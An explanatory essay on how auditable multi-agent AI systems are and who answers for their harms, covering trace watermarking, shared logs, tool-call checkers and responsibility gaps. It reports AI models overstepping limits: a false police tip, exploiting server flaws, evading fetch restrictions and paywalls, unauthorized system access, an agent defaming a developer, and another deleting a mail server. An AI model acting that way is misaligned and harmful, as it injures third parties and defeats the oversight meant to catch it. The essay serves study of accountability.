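Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose a way to leave a trace in the text itself, which they call *implicit execution tracing*. A language model writes by giving each token in its vocabulary (a word or part of a word) a score and then drawing one at random, with higher scores more likely to win. The method makes small changes to those scores:

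1. Each agent has a secret key, and a trusted auditor keeps a registry of all the keys.
2. Before each token, the agent's software shuffles the vocabulary in an order that depends on the key and the preceding text. It raises some scores slightly and lowers others, following a fixed pattern that also depends on the key, and then undoes the shuffle.
3. The model draws its next token from the adjusted scores.
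4. Later, the auditor takes the final text and repeats the shuffle for every token with every key. For token $j$ and agent $a$, the auditor looks up the pattern's value for the token that actually appeared, $x_j(a)$. With the wrong key these values average about zero, and with the right key they tend to be positive.
5. The auditor averages the values over a sliding window of $w$ tokens, normally 64:

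$$\bar{x}_t(a) = \frac{x_t(a) + x_{t+1}(a) + \cdots + x_{t+w-1}(a)}{w}$$

6. A program follows the leading agent's margin over the runner-up, marks a boundary where the margin shifts enough, and assigns each segment to the agent that leads in it.

For example, after the word "the", A's key might slightly favour "client" and B's key "customer". One such choice is very little evidence of which key was used, but the choices over a few paragraphs together indicate one key.

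The tests used teams of four to six agents, all running a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The method assigned 81.8 to 86.7 percent of tokens to the right agent. Two commercial language models that read the same text without keys got at most 32.1 percent right. Two older watermarking schemes got 74.4 to 84.2 percent right once each agent had its own key. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using a keyed signal, and the new design adds a few points.

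The same paper reports a much lower result, 21.5 to 24.5 percent, for a different task. The researchers took logs of failed runs from the Who&When benchmark, removed the agents' names, and used the signal to reconstruct who had written what. A model then read the restored log and had to name the agent that *caused the failure*. Even with the original names intact, the same model got only 33 to 54 percent right.

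Without the signal, the model scored 0 to 4.2 percent on the stripped logs. That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because those logs gave the model no names to choose from. An auditor who had a list of the members of a four-agent team could pick one at random and be right a quarter of the time. In a test that seems fairer, the researchers kept the names but cut the text at random points, which put passages under the wrong agents. Accuracy was 35 to 37 percent with the signal and 25 to 34 percent without it.

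The signal survives light editing. Deleting a quarter of the text lowered token accuracy by less than one point, and translating the text into French and back lowered it by about two. Translating it into Chinese and back, or replacing a tenth of the segments with untraced text, lowered accuracy by between five and six points. The researchers supplied the true boundaries between segments in these tests, so accuracy may fall further in practice. Heavier rewriting gradually removes the signal. If A puts B's findings into its own words, the new text should carry A's signal, even though the findings came from B.

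### What the signal leaves out

Implicit execution tracing identifies who wrote a passage, which is only a small part of an audit. If B writes that the skill requested a credit rating, the signal can be evidence that B wrote the sentence, but not that the skill made the request. Nian and colleagues count the method as partial evidence of actions because boundaries between segments sometimes match boundaries between actions. That classification seems generous for an agent whose important actions are tool calls. They acknowledge that the method can't check policies or repair an altered record.

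Another limit of the method is that it recovers the order in which the agents' segments appear in the final text, but not who communicated with whom. The recovered order matches the true order closely (0.912 to 0.949 on a scale where 1 is perfect). But if agent B's segment follows agent A's, A may never have sent B anything, because both may have reported to a third agent that joined the two segments.

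Trust between companies is another difficulty. The method assumes agents cooperate, and Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test attempts to remove or forge the signal. The auditor checks the text with the same key the agent used to write it, so anyone who obtains the registry could produce text in another company's name. A digital signature avoids this, because the key that checks a signature can't create one. Adding the signal also requires changing the model's scores, so a firm that rents a commercial model would probably need the provider to add it.

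### Joining partial records

To reach a joint verdict, the companies have to compare their records, because combining their separate verdicts can give the wrong answer. Suppose Osei approved only a check of the customer's credit rating. A's log contains that approval, and the software company's log contains a request for the full financial history. Each entry looks proper on its own, so each company could report in good faith that it found no violation. Comparing the two entries shows that the request went beyond what Osei approved.

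Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how parties with partial traces can produce a joint verdict when no single party holds the complete record. Existing standards don't solve this problem. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of agents that trade between businesses, finds that current protocols cover messages, tasks and payments but don't specify the shared record of proposals, authority and decisions.

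It is also unclear who should keep audit trails coherent across organisations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this task to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. That could work in a marketplace with one operator, but in the credit check, no single company coordinates all the parties.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that companies in a shared environment agree on a common way to identify agents and a shared tamper-evident log. Each company would sign the records of its own agents' actions. The report notes that a signature proves only that the company committed itself to the record's accuracy, not that the action happened. Signed records are still useful in a dispute, because a company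 can't change its entry in the shared log unnoticed after seeing the other companies' accounts.

Other designs have the receiving side keep the record. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the organisation that receives a request checks the sender's identity and records each allowed action in its own signed log. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes receipts attested by the receiver, and points out that in several competing schemes the agent's operator keeps the signing key. A receiver's record is harder for the sender to falsify, but the receiver's own interests can also affect what it records. For example, a credit service that returned too much data may prefer a receipt with little detail.

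*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) comes closer to a procedure for settling disputes. For each message, the companies preserve a bundle of evidence, which can include the sender's signature, proof that the message is in a log, a checkpoint signed by a witness, and the chain of permissions. A program can check the bundle years later without contacting any of the companies' systems. It accepts the bundle only if every item that an agreed policy requires is present and valid. To establish that a message arrived, it requires a receipt signed by the receiver, and a log entry is not enough.

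They tested a prototype on 300 invented healthcare workflows of four messages each, and in a separate test it rejected all 17 defective cases. But the same people controlled the log's key and the witness's key, so the test didn't involve parties who distrust one another. The prototype also checks only one event at a time, so an accepted bundle can show that B had permission to send a message, but not that the message was a sensible way to carry out Osei's request.

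Confidentiality is another obstacle, since the broker may not want Osei's firm to read its logs. Two companies can compare fingerprints to confirm that they recorded the same message, but somebody has to read the contents to judge whether a request for ten years of bank statements falls within permission to "check a customer's credit". *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) gives this job to an AI auditor running in protected hardware, which inspects one party's private material and sends the other party a signed verdict. Its protocol has passed formal security checks, but it covers only one party that holds the evidence and one that wants an answer. The credit check would need an auditor that could read several incomplete logs together, and all the companies would have to trust the hardware and the auditor's judgement.

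### Who should bear the uncertainty?

When the surviving records are consistent with both compliance and violation, the right verdict is "undecidable", but someone still bears the loss. If nothing more is done, the customer will usually bear it, and the company with the poorest log may benefit most.

Du and Chen try to remove this advantage. When a message is missing but other records show that it should exist, Audita gives each party a range of degrees of responsibility, covering every possibility consistent with the evidence. In the example of the two planners who each ordered a robot to speed up, each has a degree of one half when the records are complete. Suppose the second order is missing from the logs, although a later message cites it. The first planner's degree is 0.5 if the second planner gave the order and 1 if not, so its range is 0.5 to 1. The second planner's degree is 0.5 or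 0 in the same two cases, so its range is 0 to 0.5.

The second planner can't be fully cleared this way, because the top of the range stays at one half. Du and Chen prove that this holds generally for deletions from a sealed record. In 450 simulated deletions, the range always contained the true degree, and Audita flagged every missing message together with its author. However, the author may not be the one who deleted the message. If the broker loses a message that A wrote, Audita still flags it under A's name. And losing a message that left no citation or receipt anywhere doesn't widen any range.

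Alshammari and Bahsi's program counts missing evidence against whoever wants to rely on a claim. If the policy requires a signed receipt and the sender has none, the program rejects the claim that the message arrived, even if the sender is certain it did. This gives senders a reason to collect receipts, but a receiver who expects trouble also has a reason not to sign.

A better rule would probably resolve the uncertainty against the party that had agreed to keep the missing record. That party could have prevented the loss, and the rule would remove the incentive to keep poor logs. The companies would need to agree beforehand on what each one records and for how long. Without such an agreement, the rule could punish a company for deleting personal data on a reasonable schedule, and a claimant could gain an advantage by waiting to complain until the records had been deleted.

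Even with such an agreement, a missing log should count as a failure to keep the log, not as proof of what it might have shown. Otherwise, a storage fault at the broker could lead to a finding that B exceeded its permission. A court may still presume that the lost entry was unfavourable, depending on the law that applies.

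## How auditable are deployed agent systems, and what does better recording cost?

Nobody seems to have measured all five dimensions of auditability on a deployed agent system, but indirect evidence suggests that many systems record too little for an audit. Better recording adds only milliseconds to each tool call, but someone also has to search the records, which looks harder than making them.

Nian and colleagues group the possible improvements by when they take effect. Before deployment, developers can *detect* gaps by inspecting code and settings, but they can't see what the agent will do. During a run, software can *enforce* rules on each action and record the result. Afterwards, investigators can only *recover* what the surviving evidence contains. The previous section covered recovery. For detection and enforcement, Nian and colleagues rely on a code scanner and a program that checks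 tool calls, both built by members of their team.

### Scanning public code

The scanner, Agent Audit, reads an agent's Python code without running it. It applies 57 rules linked to a list of common agent risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Among other things, it traces text from the model into the functions that act on it and looks for credentials left in the code.

A scan of six open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, produced 617 security findings, 269 of which the scanner rated critical. About 64 percent of the findings concerned tool misuse, which here means that a tool accepts whatever the model writes without checking it. For example, a tool might pass the model's text straight to the operating system as a command.

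These security findings don't measure auditability, since a project with none could still keep no log. Nian and colleagues argue that security is a prerequisite for auditability, because a system that doesn't check tool inputs can't produce trustworthy records of actions, and a system whose agents don't authenticate one another can't support attribution. The point about authentication is convincing, since the names in a log mean little if any agent can pose as another. The point about inputs is weaker, because even when a tool will run any command, the harness can log the command exactly, and that entry would be good evidence of what went wrong unless the command altered the log.

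The number of security flaws found by the scan sets no minimum for the number of missing log fields, although Nian and colleagues call the scan a lower bound. They list predicting auditability gaps directly from code as an open problem. The audit of sixteen frameworks described earlier is more direct evidence about public code. It found no independently written record in any of them.

The number of findings is also a poor guide to the number of real flaws. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, an AI assistant with a marketplace for skills, Nian and colleagues classed 90.4 percent of the raw findings as likely false positives. A scanner that doesn't run the code can detect a risky pattern but may be unable to determine whether a check elsewhere makes it harmless. In the scan of six projects, only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier.

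Some of the six projects are research code, such as a benchmark and a simulation of characters in a small town. Nian and colleagues examined no commercial systems, and they acknowledge that such systems may have audit tools that don't appear in public code.

### What organisations can trace

Few figures are available for commercial systems. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and Strata, which sells identity software, 28 percent of organisations said they could trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

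Strata has a commercial interest in a low figure, but respondents may also have overestimated what they could do, since answering a survey doesn't require tracing an actual action. The wording is also strict, so the 28 percent would exclude an organisation that could trace actions in nine of its ten systems, as well as one that could trace nothing.

Surapani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from published work. They think every consequential action should be traceable to a human, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They found that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions from end to end. Their decision to exclude vendor marketing seems wise, but a review of published sources would miss a good in-house system that nobody has described.

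The number of actions that need tracing is also growing. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public Model Context Protocol repositories. A rising share of these tools were designed to take actions.

### Checking and signing every call

Aegis, the program that Nian and colleagues use as evidence for the enforcement stage, sits between the model's decision to call a tool and the tool itself. For each call, it works through these steps:

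1. It extracts all the text from the call's arguments, including text nested inside other values.
2. It scans that text for signs of risk and applies the firm's rules.
3. It allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a human reviewer.
4. It records the tool, the arguments, any output, the time and the decision, then links the record to the previous one by hash and signs it.

Across 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 percent of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. An agent that makes 100 tool calls would lose about one second over the whole run, while a language model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond once. The recorders described in earlier sections add about a millisecond or less, but they don't scan a call for risk first.

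False alarms are probably a bigger burden than the delay. Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 percent, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely. At that rate, a firm whose agents make 10,000 harmless calls a day would get about 120 false alarms daily. Each one either stops legitimate work or takes up a reviewer's time. Reviewers who see that many may start approving calls without reading them, and the signed approvals in the log would then be weak evidence that anyone had considered the actions.

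Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set. This is encouraging, but the set is too small to show how Aegis would do against an attacker who had studied it. The harmless calls were routine, such as database queries and file reads, so an agent that writes emails about fraud or passwords might set off more false alarms.

Aegis's records identify the immediate executor and its session, but not the full delegation chain. In the credit check from earlier sections, an investigator could see that agent B made a call but might not be able to trace it back through agent A to Osei.

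Nian and colleagues say Aegis directly supports four of their five dimensions, all except responsibility attribution. Some of them also wrote Aegis, so they are partly judging their own work. They acknowledge the overlap and say that independent replication would strengthen their case.

The timing test also doesn't measure the risk to privacy. A record with full arguments and outputs may contain every customer file the agent has opened. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, encryption and hashed summaries, but haven't shown which of these would keep the records good enough for an audit.

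### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A harmful action can go unnoticed for months even when a system keeps detailed records. In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips.

According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes, citing Anthropic's account, that the page gave no description of the perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

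Anthropic and the police both had a record of the false tip that Claude submitted. Anthropic's record was detailed enough for the company to quote the message. The police found the submission in their website's tip records after Anthropic told them about it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site had marked it as spam, and it never reached investigators. The police record is independent evidence that the submission happened, but the tip was anonymous and had no contact details, so the police had little reason to suspect that it came from an AI company's test.

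Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say they heard about it on 7 October, while Anthropic says it was 8 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Detection latency, as Nian and colleagues define it, would capture little of this delay, because it measures how soon someone *could* have found a violation in the log.

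The model may not have broken a rule. Anthropic had banned logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but it hadn't banned submitting forms in general. A program that checked the first four rules would probably have found no violation in this run, and whether a false murder tip counts as "destructive" is a matter of judgement. An automatic rule checker could therefore have missed the incident even with a complete log, because the rules were partly at fault.

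Anthropic answered for the tip as a company. Its representatives met police officials (Rosenberg, 2026, *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*), and the police publicly demanded stronger safeguards. Anthropic said that the model seemed to have been producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone, but that further analysis might change this view. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked reliably.

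The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude models ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, got around a restriction to reach paywalled data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching webpages. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had "minimal real-world impact".

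Anthropic's account of Claude's workarounds is difficult for an outsider to check. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic doesn't say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it reviewed, so readers can't estimate how common such actions are. Anthropic also withheld the names of the affected organisations, both at their request and to avoid exposing their weaknesses. The Philadelphia police identified themselves in a press release, but for most of the other cases, outsiders can't compare Anthropic's account with the affected site's own logs.

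### Finding one run among millions

Anthropic found most of these cases by reviewing stored transcripts, which it began doing in July 2026 to look for something more serious. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorized access to another organisation's real systems.

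To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. Staff noticed this in August while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The missing transcripts included evidence of a fourth incident, from January. METR's review thus helped uncover an incident before METR had read anything, because Anthropic had to gather the records for it.

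Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

Finding all four incidents again is mildly reassuring, but the searchers already knew what those incidents looked like. Claude was also reviewing the conduct of other Claude models and may share some of their blind spots. A search for break-ins could easily miss a false tip on a public form, and Anthropic looked at less serious cases only after searching for more incidents of the first kind.

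The transcript of the January incident had existed for about seven months before anyone identified it. Anthropic seems to have lacked a reliable way to tell which runs had been online. A log kept by the network would have recorded the outside connections, and Anthropic could have started with those runs instead of searching 481 million transcripts for web addresses. A field copied from each test's settings wouldn't have been enough, because in all four incidents a configuration mistake had connected the model to the internet even though it had been told it had no access.

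Anthropic did use the transcripts to test one possible explanation for the model's actions, that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. This is close to the experiments that Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend. Anthropic has published the transcript so that others can study it.

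### Filling in an Auditability Card

The table applies the six questions on Nian and colleagues' Auditability Card to two systems. The answers for Aegis come from the sample card, and those for Anthropic's webpage test come from public accounts of the false tip. The test acted on real websites, though it was not a commercial product.

| Question | Aegis | Anthropic's webpage test |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with arguments, output, time and decision | At least the form submission, including its text |
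| Which phases of a run does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not delegation chains | Unclear from public accounts |
| Which rules can a machine check? | Rules that the firm sets, with each decision stored beside the call | Probably the bans on logins, accounts and purchases, but not the ban on "destructive" submissions |
| How much of the responsibility chain is available? | The immediate executor and its session | The model and its task; the person who set up the test is unclear |
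| What protects the record from changes? | Hash chain and digital signatures | Unclear from public accounts |
| What happens if logs are missing? | No built-in recovery; depends on outside evidence | The police site's copy would remain, without the sender's identity |

The card's blanks are useful because a buyer who sees "unclear" in the row about protection knows what to ask next. Nian and colleagues say the card is valuable because it forces disclosure. They suggest that agent frameworks generate part of it automatically from their settings, and that skill marketplaces require the information before accepting a skill.

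But developers fill in their own cards, and the format includes no check on the answers. It also has no question about who reads the records or how soon. Anthropic could have answered all six questions well in July and still not have found the tip until late September. A seventh question, about how often someone reviews the records and what they look for, would have been more relevant to this case than another level of cryptographic protection.

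### What outside assessors can see

Anthropic investigated its own models and reported the findings itself. In response to the October disclosures, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a lab that works on AI oversight, called for "independent, credible, third-party verification". Transluce has an interest in the matter because it does this kind of work, but the January incident supports his argument. It went unnoticed until Anthropic prepared to show its transcripts to someone else.

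In September, Anthropic agreed to give METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, for an initial eight weeks. The wider range matters because an assessor who sees only the transcripts a company selected will miss whatever the company's search missed. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees, which is more than its other evaluators get. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

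OpenAI announced agreements in November with four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The scope will affect how much the assessors can reveal about agents' behaviour. An assessor who can search all the logs may find an incident that nobody at the company knows about, whereas one who receives a sample can mostly just check the company's interpretation of it.

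Even an assessor with full access is reading logs that the company wrote. Outside testing can provide a separate record. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, and an evaluator that runs a model on its own machines can keep its own logs. For incidents inside a company, the organisations whose systems the agent reached may have the best independent evidence. An assessor who could contact them in confidence could compare their logs with the company's transcripts, as the Philadelphia police did with a single tip.

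## When can a system be fully audited and still leave nobody answerable?

Answerability depends on an identifiable person or organisation, a duty to explain, a body entitled to ask for an explanation, and consequences that the answering party can bear. Logs cannot supply any of these. If one is missing, an investigator may know exactly what an agent did and still have nobody to answer for it.

An auditable agent system need not be accountable, even if Nian and colleagues are right that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. They say that auditability makes accountability achievable, not that it guarantees it.

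Suppose the firm's email run has a perfect log. It contains all six steps with every field, including the blocked first attempt and the human approval, and independent parties hold matching records. The run gets full marks on every metric, and the auditor can prove that the email broke the rule on customer data. In each case below, the log stays perfect and only the people and organisations around it change.

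### An operator nobody can name

Suppose the chain of responsibility ends at an account opened under a false name. Attribution completeness is still 1, because the log links every step to the account that started the task, but a regulator has no identifiable person to contact.

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, he rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word attack on his character. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that nobody claimed the agent in the following days, and that he saw no way to trace who was behind it.

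According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous. The operator called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

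The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality, which included the instruction "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when that line had appeared. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human posed as an AI. Shambaugh made these estimates without logs of the agent's activity outside GitHub, the website that hosts the code.

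A complete log from the operator's machine would have shown whether the operator asked for the attack and who wrote "Don't stand down", so nobody would have had to rely on those odds. But the log might not have included the operator's name.

The public judged the incident poorly. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link to the agent's blog. Ars Technica, a technology news site, withdrew its article because it contained quotes attributed to Shambaugh that an AI had made up.

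*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a harder case, in which no human operator remains. According to the paper, there is no technical obstacle to an agent that trades shares without human confirmation, using bank accounts it controls. Somebody must have started such an agent, but that person could since have died or lost control of it.

### Everyone kept to the rules

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of *many hands*, in which so many people contribute to a computer system that no one person seems responsible for the harm it does. Nguyen and colleagues summarise the three other barriers to accountability in her account: people treat bugs as nobody's fault, they blame a scapegoat, and owners benefit from a system while disclaiming liability for it.

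An agent's skills can produce a many-hands problem even if each one is safe. Suppose one skill retrieves a customer's file and another adds useful background to outgoing emails. A reviewer approves the first because it sends nothing outside the firm, and the second because it uses only what the agent gives it. When the agent uses both, it emails the customer's file to a stranger. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* describes this kind of case, where separately audited skills together break a regulation and no audit of a single skill could have revealed the violation.

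The paper proposes a way to divide responsibility for such a harm. It first measures how much each party $p$ raised the probability of the harm $\omega$ in a run $\tau$:

$$\kappa(p,\omega,\tau) = \Pr[\omega \mid \tau] - \Pr[\omega \mid \tau_{-p}]$$

Here $\tau_{-p}$ is the same run with that party's decisions removed or neutralised. A party's share of responsibility, $\rho(p,\omega)$, is proportional to $\kappa$ if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Whatever remains goes to institutions:

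$$\sum_{p} \rho(p,\omega) + \rho_{\mathrm{inst}}(\omega) = 1$$

In the example, removing either skill would have prevented the disclosure, so $\kappa$ is 1 for both publishers. But if neither publisher could have foreseen that an agent would combine the two skills, both their shares are zero. In the paper's worked example, the agent's developer bears some responsibility for not testing a combination. With thousands of possible combinations, though, the firm that combined these skills could test sensibly and still miss this one, in which case $\rho_{\mathrm{inst}}$ is 1.

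These shares always add up to one, unlike the degrees of responsibility that Du and Chen calculate, even when nobody answers for part of the total. The remainder falls to an "institutional layer" that had the power to close the gap, for instance through standards, certification or compensation, and failed to do so. The formula does not identify a particular body. If no institution had that power, the remainder belongs to nobody. Audita would also find nobody culpable here, because nobody breached a duty.

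Harm without any breach is probably less common than this example suggests. The same paper cites a finding that more than 90 percent of popular skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, fail a security review. For now, someone investigating a harmful combination of skills will often find at least one that should not have passed review on its own.

A fully audited system can leave nobody answerable when several parties could answer for a harm and it is unclear which of them should. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server because somebody else asked it to. Those who might answer include the person who asked, the owner, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted access to the machine, and the company that trained the model. A perfect log would show what each of them did, but the paper leaves open which of them should answer.

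A vote can also leave nobody responsible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) discusses the *discursive dilemma*, a puzzle in which a group judges several criteria separately. Suppose three reviewers decide whether an email meets three conditions, and the firm sends it if a majority finds that it meets each one.

| Reviewer | Is the recipient entitled to the data? | Is the data needed? | Did the customer consent? | Would this reviewer send it? |
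|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The firm sends it |

All three reviewers thought the email should not go out, but it did. The log proves this, so each reviewer can cite it in self-defence. The paper cites a result by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that a procedure of this kind can avoid both gaps in responsibility and fragmentation (roughly, spreading responsibility in pieces among several people) only if one person decides the outcome alone.

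### The person who clicked "approve"

Firms often give one person the final decision. In the email run, a human approved the second draft, and the perfect log contains that person's name. The approver may get the blame even if they had 30 seconds to decide, saw a green tick from the policy check, and could not open the attachment.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The operator can absorb blame that would otherwise reach others, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers. A good log can make this worse, because it gives investigators the operator's name, a time and a signature.

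Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, analyse the same problem in firms where agents write code and humans approve it. They say that a decision $D$ leaves a *responsibility vacuum* if it took effect and no entity $E$ had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it:

$$\mathrm{Vacuum}(D) \Leftrightarrow \mathrm{Occurred}(D) \wedge \forall E: \neg(\mathrm{Authority}(E,D) \wedge \mathrm{Capacity}(E,D))$$

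Capacity means having enough time, attention and access to the original material to work out what the decision does and how it could go wrong. Let $G$ be the number of decisions that need approval each day and $H$ the number that a person can properly check in that time. If understanding an email takes five minutes, one approver can check 96 in an eight-hour day. If an agent drafts 400 emails a day for that person to approve, $G$ is more than four times $H$.

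Romanchuk and Bondar argue that beyond some ratio of $G$ to $H$, reviewers can no longer check the work properly and instead approve it based on signals such as passed tests. Adding more automated tests then makes this worse, because reviewers spend their limited time on the test results instead of the code. If someone investigates later, the reviewer cites the tests, and the tests may rely on the agent's own report that it finished the work.

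An informed approval leaves the same log entry as one given as a formality. A firm could add fields recording which documents the approver opened and for how long. Those fields would show when an approver had opened nothing, but they couldn't prove that an approver with a document open was reading it.

Romanchuk and Bondar offer an argument without measurements. They say no calibration is needed because some workload will exceed any fixed human capacity. That is true, but it doesn't support their further claim that checking collapses all at once. An overloaded approver could read every fourth email carefully, which would still catch some bad ones and deter some carelessness upstream.

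They see three ways out:

- The firm can slow its agents until people can keep up.
- It can make someone responsible for a whole batch or system instead of each decision.
- It can let the system decide and accept the results as the organisation's own liability.

Romanchuk and Bondar say that giving a batch an owner makes a person responsible again, but this raises a problem for their definition, because someone who owns a batch of 400 emails will not understand each one. If they are right about batch owners, people can answer for decisions they never individually understood, provided they accepted that role and had some control over how the system worked. In that case, an approver's lack of understanding doesn't by itself leave nobody answerable.

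In the email case, a regulator can still question the approver, who can truthfully say that the firm allowed 30 seconds per email. A competent regulator would then question whoever set that limit. The system leaves nobody answerable only if the questioning stops at the approver, who had no real control, and the people who designed the process never have to explain it.

### Nobody with a right to ask

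Suppose instead that the firm knows who should explain the email, but nobody outside the firm can make that person explain it. The recipient who complained has no right to see the log, and the customer may not know about the disclosure. An internal auditor reads the perfect log, writes an accurate report and files it.

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, studied what happens after audits of AI systems. They collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and examined audit work by regulators, journalists, campaign groups, law firms and consultancies. Only some of this work led to consequences such as a fine, a redesign or a withdrawn product. They conclude that an auditor's relationship to the people with power over the system often matters more than the audit's technical details.

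Auditors differ partly in their access to a system. Regulators and some law firms have the legal authority to demand it, while other auditors usually have to test the system from outside. The company can then dispute their results or retaliate against them. The UK's Information Commissioner, which has enforcement powers, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, paid for an audit of its own tools and decided what the audit would cover. It announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, only after a campaign group filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission. Critics accused the company of misrepresenting the audit's findings. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) uses the term "audit-washing" for audits that create an impression of accountability without the substance. A firm with a perfect log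 would find this especially easy, since everything it published about the log could be true.

But auditors don't always need a legal right to ask questions. Birhane and colleagues judged that journalists' audits had the most impact of any group's, though journalists can't compel anybody to reply. Reporting by ProPublica and The Markup prompted lawsuits and regulatory action, and led to the abolition of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients. The comparison is somewhat unfair to academics, because it sets two of the most prominent news outlets against hundreds of ordinary academic papers. Much of the journalists' impact also came through courts and regulators, which have formal powers.

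These audits mostly covered platforms and systems that score people, where outsiders can often test the product or collect examples from its users. Outsiders have much less to work with when an agent sends a single email. Without the firm's log or the recipient's copy, a journalist might never learn of it.

### When the chain ends at the agent

In the last case, the log shows that the harmful step originated with the agent. The operator gave a proper instruction, the developers tested the agent well, and the agent's summary misled the approver about the email's contents. An investigator who follows the chain finds fault only with the agent.

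In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term *responsibility gap* for situations like this. He argued that the makers and operators of a machine that learns cannot predict what it will do, and that people can't fairly be held responsible for what they can't predict or control. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), he concluded that society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for what they do.

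Holding the agent itself to account achieves little. MJ Rathbun published an apology to Shambaugh but, according to Nguyen and colleagues, immediately carried on submitting code to other projects. The operator could shut the agent down, or GitHub could close its account, which would prevent further harm but wouldn't make anybody explain what happened.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) notes in its literature review that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci identified four types of gap in 2021, where Matthias had written of only one. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their part in what a system did, and in a public accountability gap, officials can't explain a decision to the public. In an active responsibility gap, people don't see it as their job to prevent harm. A perfect log should help people explain themselves, but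 it can't make anyone culpable if everybody behaved reasonably.

### Do responsibility gaps exist?

Some philosophers think the worry about responsibility gaps is mistaken. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology has created no such gap, because the ways people hold one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new kinds of machine. People can ask who should put things right, for example, as well as who deserves blame. Peter Königs was more cautious in 2022, asking those who believe in gaps to specify when one would occur and why it would be so bad.

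*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the gap "a mirage". It argues that a system either has the full capacity to follow norms or has none, and that current AI systems have none. It concludes that all responsibility stays with the people who design, deploy and operate these systems.

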